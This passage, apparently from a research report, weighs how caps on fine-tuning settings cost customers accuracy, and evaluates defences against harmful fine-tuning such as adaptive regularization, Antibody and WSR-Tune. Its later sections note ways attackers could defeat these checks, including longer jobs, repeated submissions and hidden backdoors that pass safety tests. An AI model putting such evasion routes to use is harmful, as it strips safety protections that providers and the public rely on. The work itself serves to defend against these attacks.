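Again, two limits that each lower the score by about a point or less lower it much more together. This is partly because Lee and colleagues set the scaling constant α equal to the rank, which makes a smaller adapter change the model less at the same learning rate (see the section on adapter size). To reach about 48.4%, the rank-128 adapter needed a learning rate of 0.00002 and the rank-8 adapter needed 0.0002. If the customer could also cut the batch size to 16, the rank-8 adapter would reach 46.5% under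 the 0.00002 cap, recovering most of the loss.

A provider could probably avoid much of this by keeping α the same at every rank. Thinking Machines, an AI company with its own tuning service, kept α at 32 in *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025) and found that the best learning rate changed by a factor of less than two between rank 4 and rank 512. However, *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* describes a best rate that shifts whenever the adapter changes size. A provider that caps both learning rate and rank therefore needs to measure the lost customization value under its own scaling rule.

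These accuracy losses matter because they occur at learning rates low enough to affect safety. In the Qwen2.5-1.5B experiments on refusals, a rank-32 adapter did little harm at a learning rate of 0.00001 but a lot at 0.00005. A cap at about 0.00001 would have lowered accuracy by 10.7 points in the Gemma sweep and 6.5 in the Qwen3 sweep, even with the other settings unrestricted. However, the harm and accuracy results come from different models and tasks, so together they aren't a trade-off that any one customer would face. Lee and colleagues also used base models, which haven't had the chat training that hosted models have.

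### The same cap under different training methods

How much a learning-rate cap hurts results depends on how the provider initializes and structures the adapter. PiSSA, a version of LoRA, builds the starting adapter from the strongest components of the original weights. On Gemma-3-1B with a batch size of 16, it reached 20.6% at a learning rate of 0.00011, where ordinary LoRA reached 18.4%. A cap at that rate would have barely reduced a PiSSA customer's results.

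Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to curvature, because higher curvature calls for a lower learning rate. On Qwen3-0.6B, PiSSA started with about ten times the curvature of ordinary LoRA and needed about a tenth of the learning rate. A provider could therefore switch to PiSSA so that a low learning-rate cap reduces customization value less. But the cap might also lose much of its safety benefit, because the same learning rate would then change the model's answers more.

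Other methods do worse under a low learning-rate cap. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) compares many variants of LoRA on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the HiRA variant scored 53.19, 16.6 points below ordinary LoRA at the same rate.

After Lee and colleagues tuned the learning rate, ordinary LoRA and competing methods scored within about two points of one another, so the choice of method makes little difference to the best achievable score. It matters a lot, however, when the provider caps the learning rate.

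### When a small adapter runs out of room

A cap on rank alone reduces customization value only slightly until the customer has a lot of data. Thinking Machines tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512, searching for the best learning rate each time. High-rank adapters learned as well as models with all their weights trained. Low-rank adapters did too at first, but fell behind after a number of steps that depended on their rank.

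Thinking Machines explains this as a shortage of capacity. Earlier research suggests that a neural network can store about 2 bits per parameter, and training text usually carries about 1 bit per token. If the training answers contain D tokens and a rank-1 adapter has p parameters, these figures imply that the customer needs a rank of about

r ≈ D / (2p)

For Llama-3.1-8B, p is about 3 million. A customer with 1,000 answers of 200 tokens has D = 200,000, so even a rank-1 adapter has 30 times the capacity it needs. With 100,000 such answers, the formula gives a rank of 3.3. These estimates are for memorizing the whole dataset, which takes more capacity than learning the general pattern in it.

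A test by Baseten (2025), a company that hosts AI models, fits the formula quite well. Baseten tuned a model to write clinical notes, with about 1,000 tokens per answer. At 30,000 examples, adapters of rank 1 and 4 began to do worse than full fine-tuning, while rank 8 and above still matched it. The formula gives a rank of 5 for a model with Llama-3.1-8B's dimensions. The fit may be partly luck, because p depends on the model.

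Reinforcement learning needs even less capacity. In one of Thinking Machines' experiments, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems. If each attempt provides about one bit, the job provides 320,000 bits, roughly a tenth of the number of parameters in a rank-1 adapter. Rank-1 adapters learned as well as full fine-tuning, so even the strictest rank cap would probably not have reduced performance for customers running this kind of job.

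Restricting which matrices customers can train could reduce customization value more than restricting rank. Thinking Machines compared adapters on a model's attention matrices, which carry information between words, with adapters on its MLP matrices, which process each word's representation separately. A rank-256 adapter on the attention matrices did worse than a rank-128 adapter on the MLP matrices, although the two had almost the same number of parameters. If a provider excluded the MLP matrices for safety reasons, customers couldn't make up for the loss by using a higher rank.

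A minimum batch size can make fine-tuned models worse. On 10,000 reasoning examples, Thinking Machines found that both LoRA and full fine-tuning did best with small batches. Large batches hurt LoRA more, and raising its rank didn't help.

### What providers advise

Providers' advice suggests that most customers need only small changes from the defaults. Google and OpenAI both recommend starting with the defaults for a first job. Google Cloud chose its defaults by benchmarking for output quality, and it suggests a higher learning-rate multiplier for faster convergence or a lower one to avoid overfitting. AWS notes that smaller datasets generally need more epochs than Nova's default of two.

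OpenAI advises adding one or two epochs if the model doesn't follow the training data closely enough. It says this problem is more common for tasks with one correct answer, such as classification. If the answers become too uniform, it advises removing one or two. A customer who follows this advice will rarely come near OpenAI's limit of 50 epochs.

OpenAI suggests improving the training data before changing the settings, and expects about the same improvement each time the number of examples doubles. This gives a way to express the cost of a limit as extra data. If the limit costs c points and each doubling adds d points, the customer needs about

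2^(c/d)

times as many examples to make up the loss. With c = 4 and d = 2, that is four times as many. OpenAI suggests a simple way to estimate d, which is to tune on half the data and compare the result with the full set. The calculation assumes that the limit doesn't reduce the benefit of the additional examples, which may be false for a tight cap on rank.

Provider advice is weak evidence about the customers whom limits would hurt most, because it describes typical jobs and the providers don't publish the tests behind it.

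### AWS's experiments with Claude 3 Haiku

The most detailed results from a hosted service are for Claude 3 Haiku, which customers can no longer tune. AWS's *Best practices and lessons for fine-tuning Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku* (November 1, 2024) describes tuning the model on 10,000 questions about financial tables and text. Results are reported as F1 scores, which measure how closely the words in an answer match those in the correct one.

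| Model | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, tuned | 91.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 73.2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 76.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.0% |

The tuned model beat two larger and more expensive ones. According to AWS, choosing the learning-rate multiplier and batch size improved results by 2% to 10% across tasks. AWS published the best settings for each dataset size but not the scores for the other combinations, so C(P) can't be calculated for a particular limit.

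AWS's 2% to 10% range still allows a rough estimate if it applies to the financial questions and, like AWS's other percentages, is relative to the lower score. Without adjusting the two settings, the customer would then have scored between 83% and 89% instead of 91.2%. Tuning would still have been worthwhile, because the customer would have kept between about half and nine-tenths of the 18-point gain.

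AWS recommends different batch sizes for different amounts of data:

- under 500 examples, a batch size of 4 to 16
- 500 to 1,000 examples, 16 to 32
- 1,000 examples or more, 32 to 64

It found that larger datasets benefited from higher learning rates, while smaller ones needed more epochs. With 1,000 to 10,000 examples, learning rate affected the score more than batch size did. With 32 to 100 examples, batch size mattered most.

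These customers gained more than accuracy. The tuned model's answers to the financial questions were 35% shorter on average, which makes them cheaper to produce. Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) reports that tuning the model to moderate online comments raised accuracy from 81.5% to 99.6% and cut tokens per query by 85%. A full measure of C(P) would include such savings. However, both companies were promoting the service and probably chose tasks on which tuning worked well.

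### Which customers lose most

Customers with small datasets would lose most from limits on epochs and batch size. A customer with 100 examples who uses a batch size of 4 and 5 epochs gets 125 training steps. A minimum batch size of 32 and a maximum of 2 epochs would cut that to 8. A higher learning rate could make up for some of the lost steps. Thinking Machines has preliminary evidence that the best learning rate for LoRA is about 15 times the best rate for full fine-tuning in jobs of under roughly 100 steps, compared with 10 times in longer ones. A cap on the learning rate would therefore also affect short jobs more.

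A long minimum warm-up would also be a problem for customers with small datasets. For Nova Lite, AWS recommends dividing the number of examples by 160 to choose the number of warm-up steps, which gives only 2 steps for 320 examples. But a cap on adapter rank would hardly affect these customers, because their data would fit in the smallest adapter.

Customers whose task is far from the model's training seem to lose most from a low learning rate. In Lee and colleagues' results, at the same rank and batch size, a cap of 0.00002 would lower Gemma-3-1B's best score from 20.5% to 9.1%, but Qwen3-0.6B's only from 49.6% to 48.4%. Thinking Machines points out that Qwen3's original training included data that improved its mathematics, so Qwen3 may have needed to learn little more than how to present its answers, while Gemma had to learn more of the mathematics. The models differ in other ways too,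 so this comparison is only suggestive.

Kim and colleagues found that low learning rates could preserve usefulness. This may be partly because they measured usefulness with general conversation, which chat models already do well.

**Customers who want to teach a model new knowledge** need the most training, but limits may hurt them less than it seems. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on code and mathematics. LoRA did worse when the model trained further on large amounts of raw text, but in ordinary instruction tuning a higher rank closed most of the gap. A rank cap would therefore hurt a customer trying to teach a whole field more than one trying to teach a format.

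AWS rates the chance of teaching Claude 3 Haiku new general knowledge through fine-tuning as low, and through putting the relevant documents in the prompt as medium. For a consistent format or tone, it rates fine-tuning very high. If these ratings are right, many customers who want to teach the model new knowledge would do better without fine-tuning, whatever the limits. Customers who need the model to learn a skill that documents in a prompt can't provide would lose the most from the limits.

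Epoch limits can also hurt customers with plenty of data, since accuracy in the January 2026 experiments generally kept improving with more epochs.

### The objection that developers need control

Labunets and colleagues object to limits on training settings because ordinary developers need the same control that attackers exploit. They give the example of a minimum learning rate, which would exclude settings that some developers need, because the recommended rate varies with the size of the dataset and small rates often make training more stable. They add that hosting fine-tuning is expensive, so a loss of usefulness could be "devastating to the economics" of the service.

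The published sweeps support the premise that different jobs need different learning rates, but they don't show that every restriction greatly reduces customization value. Labunets and colleagues did not measure how much accuracy developers would lose. Their argument against a particular limit holds only if C(P) is large for many customers, which depends on where the provider sets the limit.

Google restricted its settings anyway, so it evidently considered the loss acceptable, although it published no estimate either. We can roughly check Google's minimum of 0.001 against Lee and colleagues' results if we assume that the number was a learning rate and not a multiplier. The lowest rate they tested above that minimum was 0.0011. For Gemma-3-1B, the minimum would have lowered the score by only 0.1 points, because the customer could have switched to a batch size of 128. For Qwen3-0.6B with a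 rank-128 adapter and a batch size of 64, it would have lowered the score by 8.8 points. If the number was a multiplier, the reduction would probably have been close to zero.

Google's minimum batch size of 4 seems to take away little customization value by comparison. Claude 3 customers on Bedrock had the same minimum, and AWS didn't recommend anything smaller even for the smallest datasets.

Customers who keep the default settings would notice no difference, so the loss would fall on the smaller group who adjust them. That group could still matter a lot to the provider if it includes the provider's largest customers. Google's restriction was too brief to show whether developers would leave.

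### What OpenAI's closure says about demand

OpenAI has given no reason for closing self-serve fine-tuning. Too few customers may have valued it to justify the expense, in which case limits on customer control would also take away little value in total. But the service may have been expensive to run even with healthy demand, or newer models may have followed instructions in prompts well enough to make much of the tuning unnecessary.

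Other companies still see a market. AWS's *Customize Amazon Nova models with Amazon Bedrock fine-tuning* (April 2026) promotes tuning to customers without deep machine learning expertise, who can use their tuned models at the standard price per request without reserving computing capacity. Thinking Machines offers a tuning service for more technical users, and its *LoRA Primer* describes the learning rate as usually the most important setting. These offers show what the companies hope to sell, but they are no better than OpenAI's closure as a measure of how many customers are buying.

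Even a real fall in demand would be weak evidence about C(P) for the customers who remain. Customers whose needs a good prompt can meet would probably leave first. Those who stayed would be the ones who gain most from tuning, so they might lose more value on average under a tight limit than the original group would have.

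## Which limits would cost customers least?

Safer default settings would restrict customers least, because anyone who needs other settings can override them, but an attacker could override them too. Among limits that customers can't override, a joint limit on learning rate and training length would probably burden them least, with the provider running extra safety tests on jobs outside the limit instead of refusing them. A provider could also leave the settings unrestricted and change the training procedure. Some procedures have kept harm low with little loss of performance on the customer's task, but they can still fail at high learning rates or on data that looks harmless.

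### Four ways to design a limit

| Design | Effect on accidental harm | Effect on attackers | Cost to customers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer defaults, with an override | Protects customers who keep the defaults | None | Weaker results for customers who never adjust them | Tests of gentler settings on small open models |
| Joint limit on learning rate, steps and batch size | Blocks the heaviest jobs | Small, unless the limit is very tight | Lower than separate caps that allow the same maximum | Proposal |
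| Wider ranges for vetted customers | None for vetted customers | Keeps unvetted attackers in the narrow range | Paperwork and delay | Proposal |
| Extra tests outside a standard range | Catches damage that the tests cover | Catches openly harmful models | Delay, and some rejected models | Proposal |

The three proposals are based on reasoning and on experiments that did not test them. Safer defaults have more direct support, because Kim, Kwak and colleagues more than halved the measured harm in three model families by choosing gentler settings.

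By the previous section's definition, a default has no customization cost, because the customer's best settings remain available. But many customers never look for them. In Lee and colleagues' tests on Gemma-3-1B, a customer who kept a default learning rate of 0.00002 would have got a model that scored little more than half as well as one trained with the best settings. A provider could reduce this loss by telling customers when a job seems to have stopped too early, for example because the error on held-out examples was still falling.

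Vetting customers guards only against deliberate misuse. A hospital that passes an identity check can still accidentally train its model to stop refusing harmful requests, so a provider that gives vetted customers a wider range of settings should also test their models more thoroughly. The burden of vetting would fall mostly on small companies and independent researchers, who have less of a track record to show.

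Extra testing checks the finished model instead of its settings, so a customer whose data does almost no damage, like the ORCA examples described earlier, could train for as long as the task requires and still pass. Providers already test tuned models, so they would only need to add requests, languages and system prompts for unusual jobs. If a tenth of jobs needed four times the 13 minutes of testing in Fraser and colleagues' log, the average job would take about 4 minutes longer. But a model with a hidden backdoor could still pass, and an attacker could submit many jobs and keep the ones that pass.

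### A worked example of a joint limit

Suppose a provider caps the learning rate at 0.00005 and training at 5 epochs. Two customers each have 1,600 examples and use a batch size of 16, so an epoch takes 100 steps.

| | Job A | Job B |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.00005 |
| Epochs | 10 | 4 |
| Steps | 1,000 | 400 |
| Learning rate × steps | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Separate caps | Rejected | Permitted |
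| Joint limit of 0.02 | Permitted | Permitted |

The separate caps reject job A because it runs for 10 epochs, but they would permit 5 epochs at the highest learning rate, which has a larger product of 0.025. A joint limit of 0.02 permits both jobs and blocks that combination. It also accounts for batch size, which an epoch cap does not.

A joint limit of 0.025 would permit every job that the separate caps permit at this batch size, and others besides. Customers could only gain, but the worst an attacker could do would stay the same or get worse. To make the service safer, the provider has to set the limit lower, and the hope is that customers would lose less than under separate caps because they can choose how to use the training they are allowed.

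Lee and colleagues' results suggest that it is valuable for customers to be free to adjust learning rate and batch size together. On Gemma-3-1B, a learning rate of 0.0002 with a batch size of 16 scored 20.0%, and 0.00063 with a batch size of 64 scored 20.5%. The ratios of learning rate to batch size were similar, at about 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ and 0.98 × 10⁻⁵. A maximum learning rate of 0.0002 and a minimum batch size of 128, set separately, would have blocked both jobs.

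Two jobs with equal products can still do different amounts of harm. On ordinary data, job B would probably do more damage, because the curvature effect described in the section on learning rate grows with the number of steps times the square of the learning rate, which is 2.5 times as large for job B. On openly harmful data, job A might do more. In Rosati and colleagues' experiments, the lowest learning rate reached the harm threshold at about a quarter of the product that the highest rate needed. Harm also depends on the content of the data, which no formula based on settings can account for.

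A more general limit would be

ηᵖ × T ≤ C

where η is the learning rate, T the number of steps, and the provider chooses p and C. Setting p to 1 gives the simple product. The random-walk estimate that fitted Qi and colleagues' benign results corresponds to p = 2, while Rosati and colleagues' harmful results fit a p of about 0.6. One formula therefore can't suit both kinds of data. A provider could instead test several learning rates on benign and harmful files, find the longest safe job for each, and publish the lower number of steps as the maximum at that rate.

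### Averaging the weights

Kim, Kwak and colleagues also changed the training procedure, by keeping a moving average of the weights. In its standard form, the method has three steps:

1. Training runs as usual and produces new weights w_t at step t.
2. After each step, a second copy of the weights, which starts out identical to the original model, moves a small part of the way towards w_t.
3. When training ends, the customer gets the second copy.

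If w̄ is the averaged copy and m is the share of it that each update keeps, then

w̄_t = m × w̄_(t−1) + (1 − m) × w_t

With m = 0.99, for example, averaging removes most of the random jitter in a weight but only delays steady movement. If training pushes a weight steadily in one direction, the averaged copy has moved 37% as far as the ordinary weight after 100 steps and 90% as far after 1,000. If the weight only jitters randomly around a fixed value, the averaged copy shows about 7% of the jitter.

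This should help benign customers more than it hinders attackers. Noisy updates probably cause some of the accidental damage, whereas harmful examples seem to push the weights in a consistent direction. With m = 0.99, an attacker could make up for the delay in a 100-step job by training for about 183 steps. The delay also slows learning on the customer's task, so a provider would need to compare task scores as well as harm.

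Averaging lowered the harm rate on Dolly from 4.6% to 2.7%, but this result alone doesn't show how well averaging works at other learning rates or over more epochs. If the calculation above is right, averaging should have less effect as jobs get longer.

### A penalty that depends on risk

Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, use a penalty that gets stronger when the training data looks dangerous. They call the method adaptive regularization. It works as follows:

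1. The original model reads each prompt in the customer's file. A simple classifier uses the model's internal activations to give the prompt a risk score s between 0 and 1. In another version, a second language model judges the answers instead.
2. During training, the provider measures how far the tuned model's predictions have moved from the original model's. The measure is called the KL divergence.
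3. For each batch, training minimizes

(1 − β) × task loss + β × KL divergence, where β = 0.1 + 0.8 × s

Training puts 90% of the weight on the customer's task when a batch has no apparent risk, and 90% on staying close to the original model when a batch has the highest risk score.

The researchers trained five open models on 300 harmful examples for 20 epochs. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the attack success rate to between 96% and 97%, while adaptive regularization kept it between 1.7% and 9.1%. Adapting the penalty's weight made almost no difference on this data. With the weight fixed at 90%, the attack success rates for the two models they tested this way were 6.7% and 9.3%, compared with 6.7% and 9.1% for the adaptive version.

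Adapting the penalty makes more sense for mixed files, where a heavy fixed penalty would also limit learning from harmless examples. When harmful examples made up 1% to 9% of an Alpaca file, ordinary tuning gave rates of 63% to 95%, and the adaptive method gave 1% to 9%. Quality fell slightly. When a judge compared the models' answers with reference answers, the adaptive models had a lower win rate than the ordinarily tuned ones in 21 of 25 comparisons, and their win rate was 2 percentage points lower on average across all 25.

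On school mathematics, models tuned with the adaptive method scored 3 to 4 points higher than ordinarily tuned ones. This looks even better than the other results, but it is weak evidence about what customers would lose, because ordinary tuning had left four of the five models worse at mathematics than no tuning at all. A penalty that pulls a model back towards its original state would help those four even if they learned nothing from tuning.

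The method worked less well against the obedience examples described earlier. It lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate only from 22.8% to 16.0%, probably because those examples contain nothing openly harmful for the classifier to detect.

Goel and colleagues tested their defence on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at learning rates from 0.0000002 to 0.0002. Harm stayed low at every rate, while a defence with fixed constraints performed much worse at the higher rates. Every run used 20 epochs, so the results don't show how their defence performs in shorter or longer jobs.

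Memory could be a problem for a provider. The method needs the original model's predictions for every example. Storing them takes about 74 GB for 300 long examples and would take about 2.5 TB for 10,000. Keeping the original model in memory instead roughly doubles training memory.

### Giving suspicious examples less weight

*Antibody* combines safety training before release with a change to the customer's fine-tuning job. The provider first trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and also trains it so that a small update towards harmful answers barely improves its fit to those answers. Harmful examples in a customer's file then produce only small gradients at first.

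During the customer's job, the provider compares how likely the model is to give the target answer y with how likely it is to give a stock refusal:

r = log [p(y | x) / p(refusal | x)]

Here x is the request. A harmful example should get a low score, because a safe model would rather refuse. Example i then gets the weight

wᵢ = exp(rᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/τ)

where the sum covers the batch and τ controls how much the weights differ. Suppose τ is 1 and a batch has three examples with a score of 2 and one with a score of −2. The first three get about 33% of the weight each, and the last gets 0.6%.

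The researchers tuned Llama-2-7B on four tasks, with harmful examples making up 20% of each file. The average share of harmful answers fell from 33.6% with ordinary training to 7.0% with their method, and the average task score rose slightly, from 62.6% to 63.5%. The method did worst on general instructions, where 24.2% of answers were still harmful and the task score fell from 61.4% to 58.1%.

Both stages helped reduce harmful answers. On school mathematics, the flatter starting point alone cut them from 23.9% to 13.0%, and weighting the examples cut them to 4.4%. Training the model before release to keep refusing after a simulated attack reduced them to 1.2%.

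Antibody's weights in a batch always add up to 1, so they can't suppress every example in it. If a whole file is harmful, its examples still get as much weight on average as in ordinary training, and only the preparation before release offers protection. The main comparison of different mixtures stopped at 25% harmful examples. Antibody would therefore work best alongside a filter that catches files made up mostly of harmful examples.

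Of the procedures described here, Antibody has the clearest tests across learning rates and epochs. Its protection held at every number of epochs tested but weakened at the highest learning rates. A provider using Antibody would still need to cap the learning rate, but might be able to set a higher cap. The previous section's results suggest that this could improve accuracy by several points for some customers.

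### Freezing what refusals depend on

Another approach is to freeze the parts of the model that matter most for refusals, but individual weights may be the wrong parts to freeze. Suppose a refusal depends on the sum of two weights. Freezing one weight doesn't protect the refusal, because training can still change the other. If the provider instead describes the pair by their sum and difference, it can freeze the sum and let training change the difference.

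Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, apply this idea to whole weight matrices. Their method, WSR-Tune, has four steps:

1. Run harmful requests paired with refusals through the model, and record the inputs to each weight matrix W.
2. Find the main directions in those inputs, use them as the columns of a matrix U, and rewrite the weights as W̃ = WU. This changes how the provider describes the model but not how it behaves.
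3. Measure how strongly each number in W̃ affects the loss on refusals, and freeze the top 10%.
4. Train the other numbers on the customer's data.

The next table compares three of the procedures on school mathematics. In each pair of numbers, the first is the result of ordinary training and the second is the result of the procedure. The harm rates are not comparable between rows because the models, tests and data differ, and only the Antibody file contained harmful examples.

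| Method and model | Harm rate | Task accuracy | Learning rates tested | Epochs tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive regularization, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.3% and 2.7% | 73.6% and 77.2% | Several | 20 only |
| Antibody, Llama-2-7B | 23.9% and 1.2% | 10.9% and 15.1% | Several | 10 to 100 |
| WSR-Tune, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 20.8% and 6.9% | 41.2% and 39.0% | No sweep | 3 only |

On five other models, WSR-Tune lowered harm and raised task accuracy, although on Gemma-2-9B harm fell only from 5.4% to 5.0%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, most of the benefit came from freezing rather than from the new description of the weights. Freezing the most important 10% of the original weights already reduced harm to 9.2%, with an accuracy of 40.4%.

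Kim, Won and colleagues used only harmless customer data, so their results are weak evidence about attackers. They measured harm mostly with requests rewritten to get around refusals. When harmful requests were not rewritten, the Llama-2 model answered none of them, even after ordinary tuning. They also used only one random seed, and freezing 30% of the numbers led to more harm (8.1%) than freezing 10%, so differences of a percentage point or two may be noise.

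### Calibration for every model

A provider has to work out a limit separately for each model. Suppose it tests four learning rates and three batch sizes on five datasets, with three random seeds, for a total of 180 jobs. If each job takes as long as the one Fraser and colleagues logged, with the tests repeated after each of four epochs, the total is about 280 hours. The provider can run jobs in parallel, but large models would take longer. Testing after each epoch can replace separate jobs of different lengths, but only approximately, because many training programs lower the learning rate according to the planned length of the job.

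The provider then has to repeat the work whenever it changes the model or the optimizer. In the Qwen2.5-1.5B experiments, replacing AdamW with Muon removed most of the harm at the same learning rate. After such a switch, a limit calibrated for AdamW could be needlessly strict. Switching from Muon to AdamW could leave the old limit far too loose, and in either case customers would see the same permitted range as before.

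A provider that changes the training procedure would still have to do this work for each new model. Adaptive regularization needs a classifier trained on each model's activations, and Antibody needs new safety training before release. WSR-Tune needs a new matrix U for each weight matrix. Computing these took under 10 minutes for Llama-2-7B-Chat, while the customer's job took 39 minutes. The provider would also have to check that the method protects the new model at every learning rate and job length it permits. It could rerun a small set of benign and harmful jobs before each model change, and keep customers on the old version until the new one passes.
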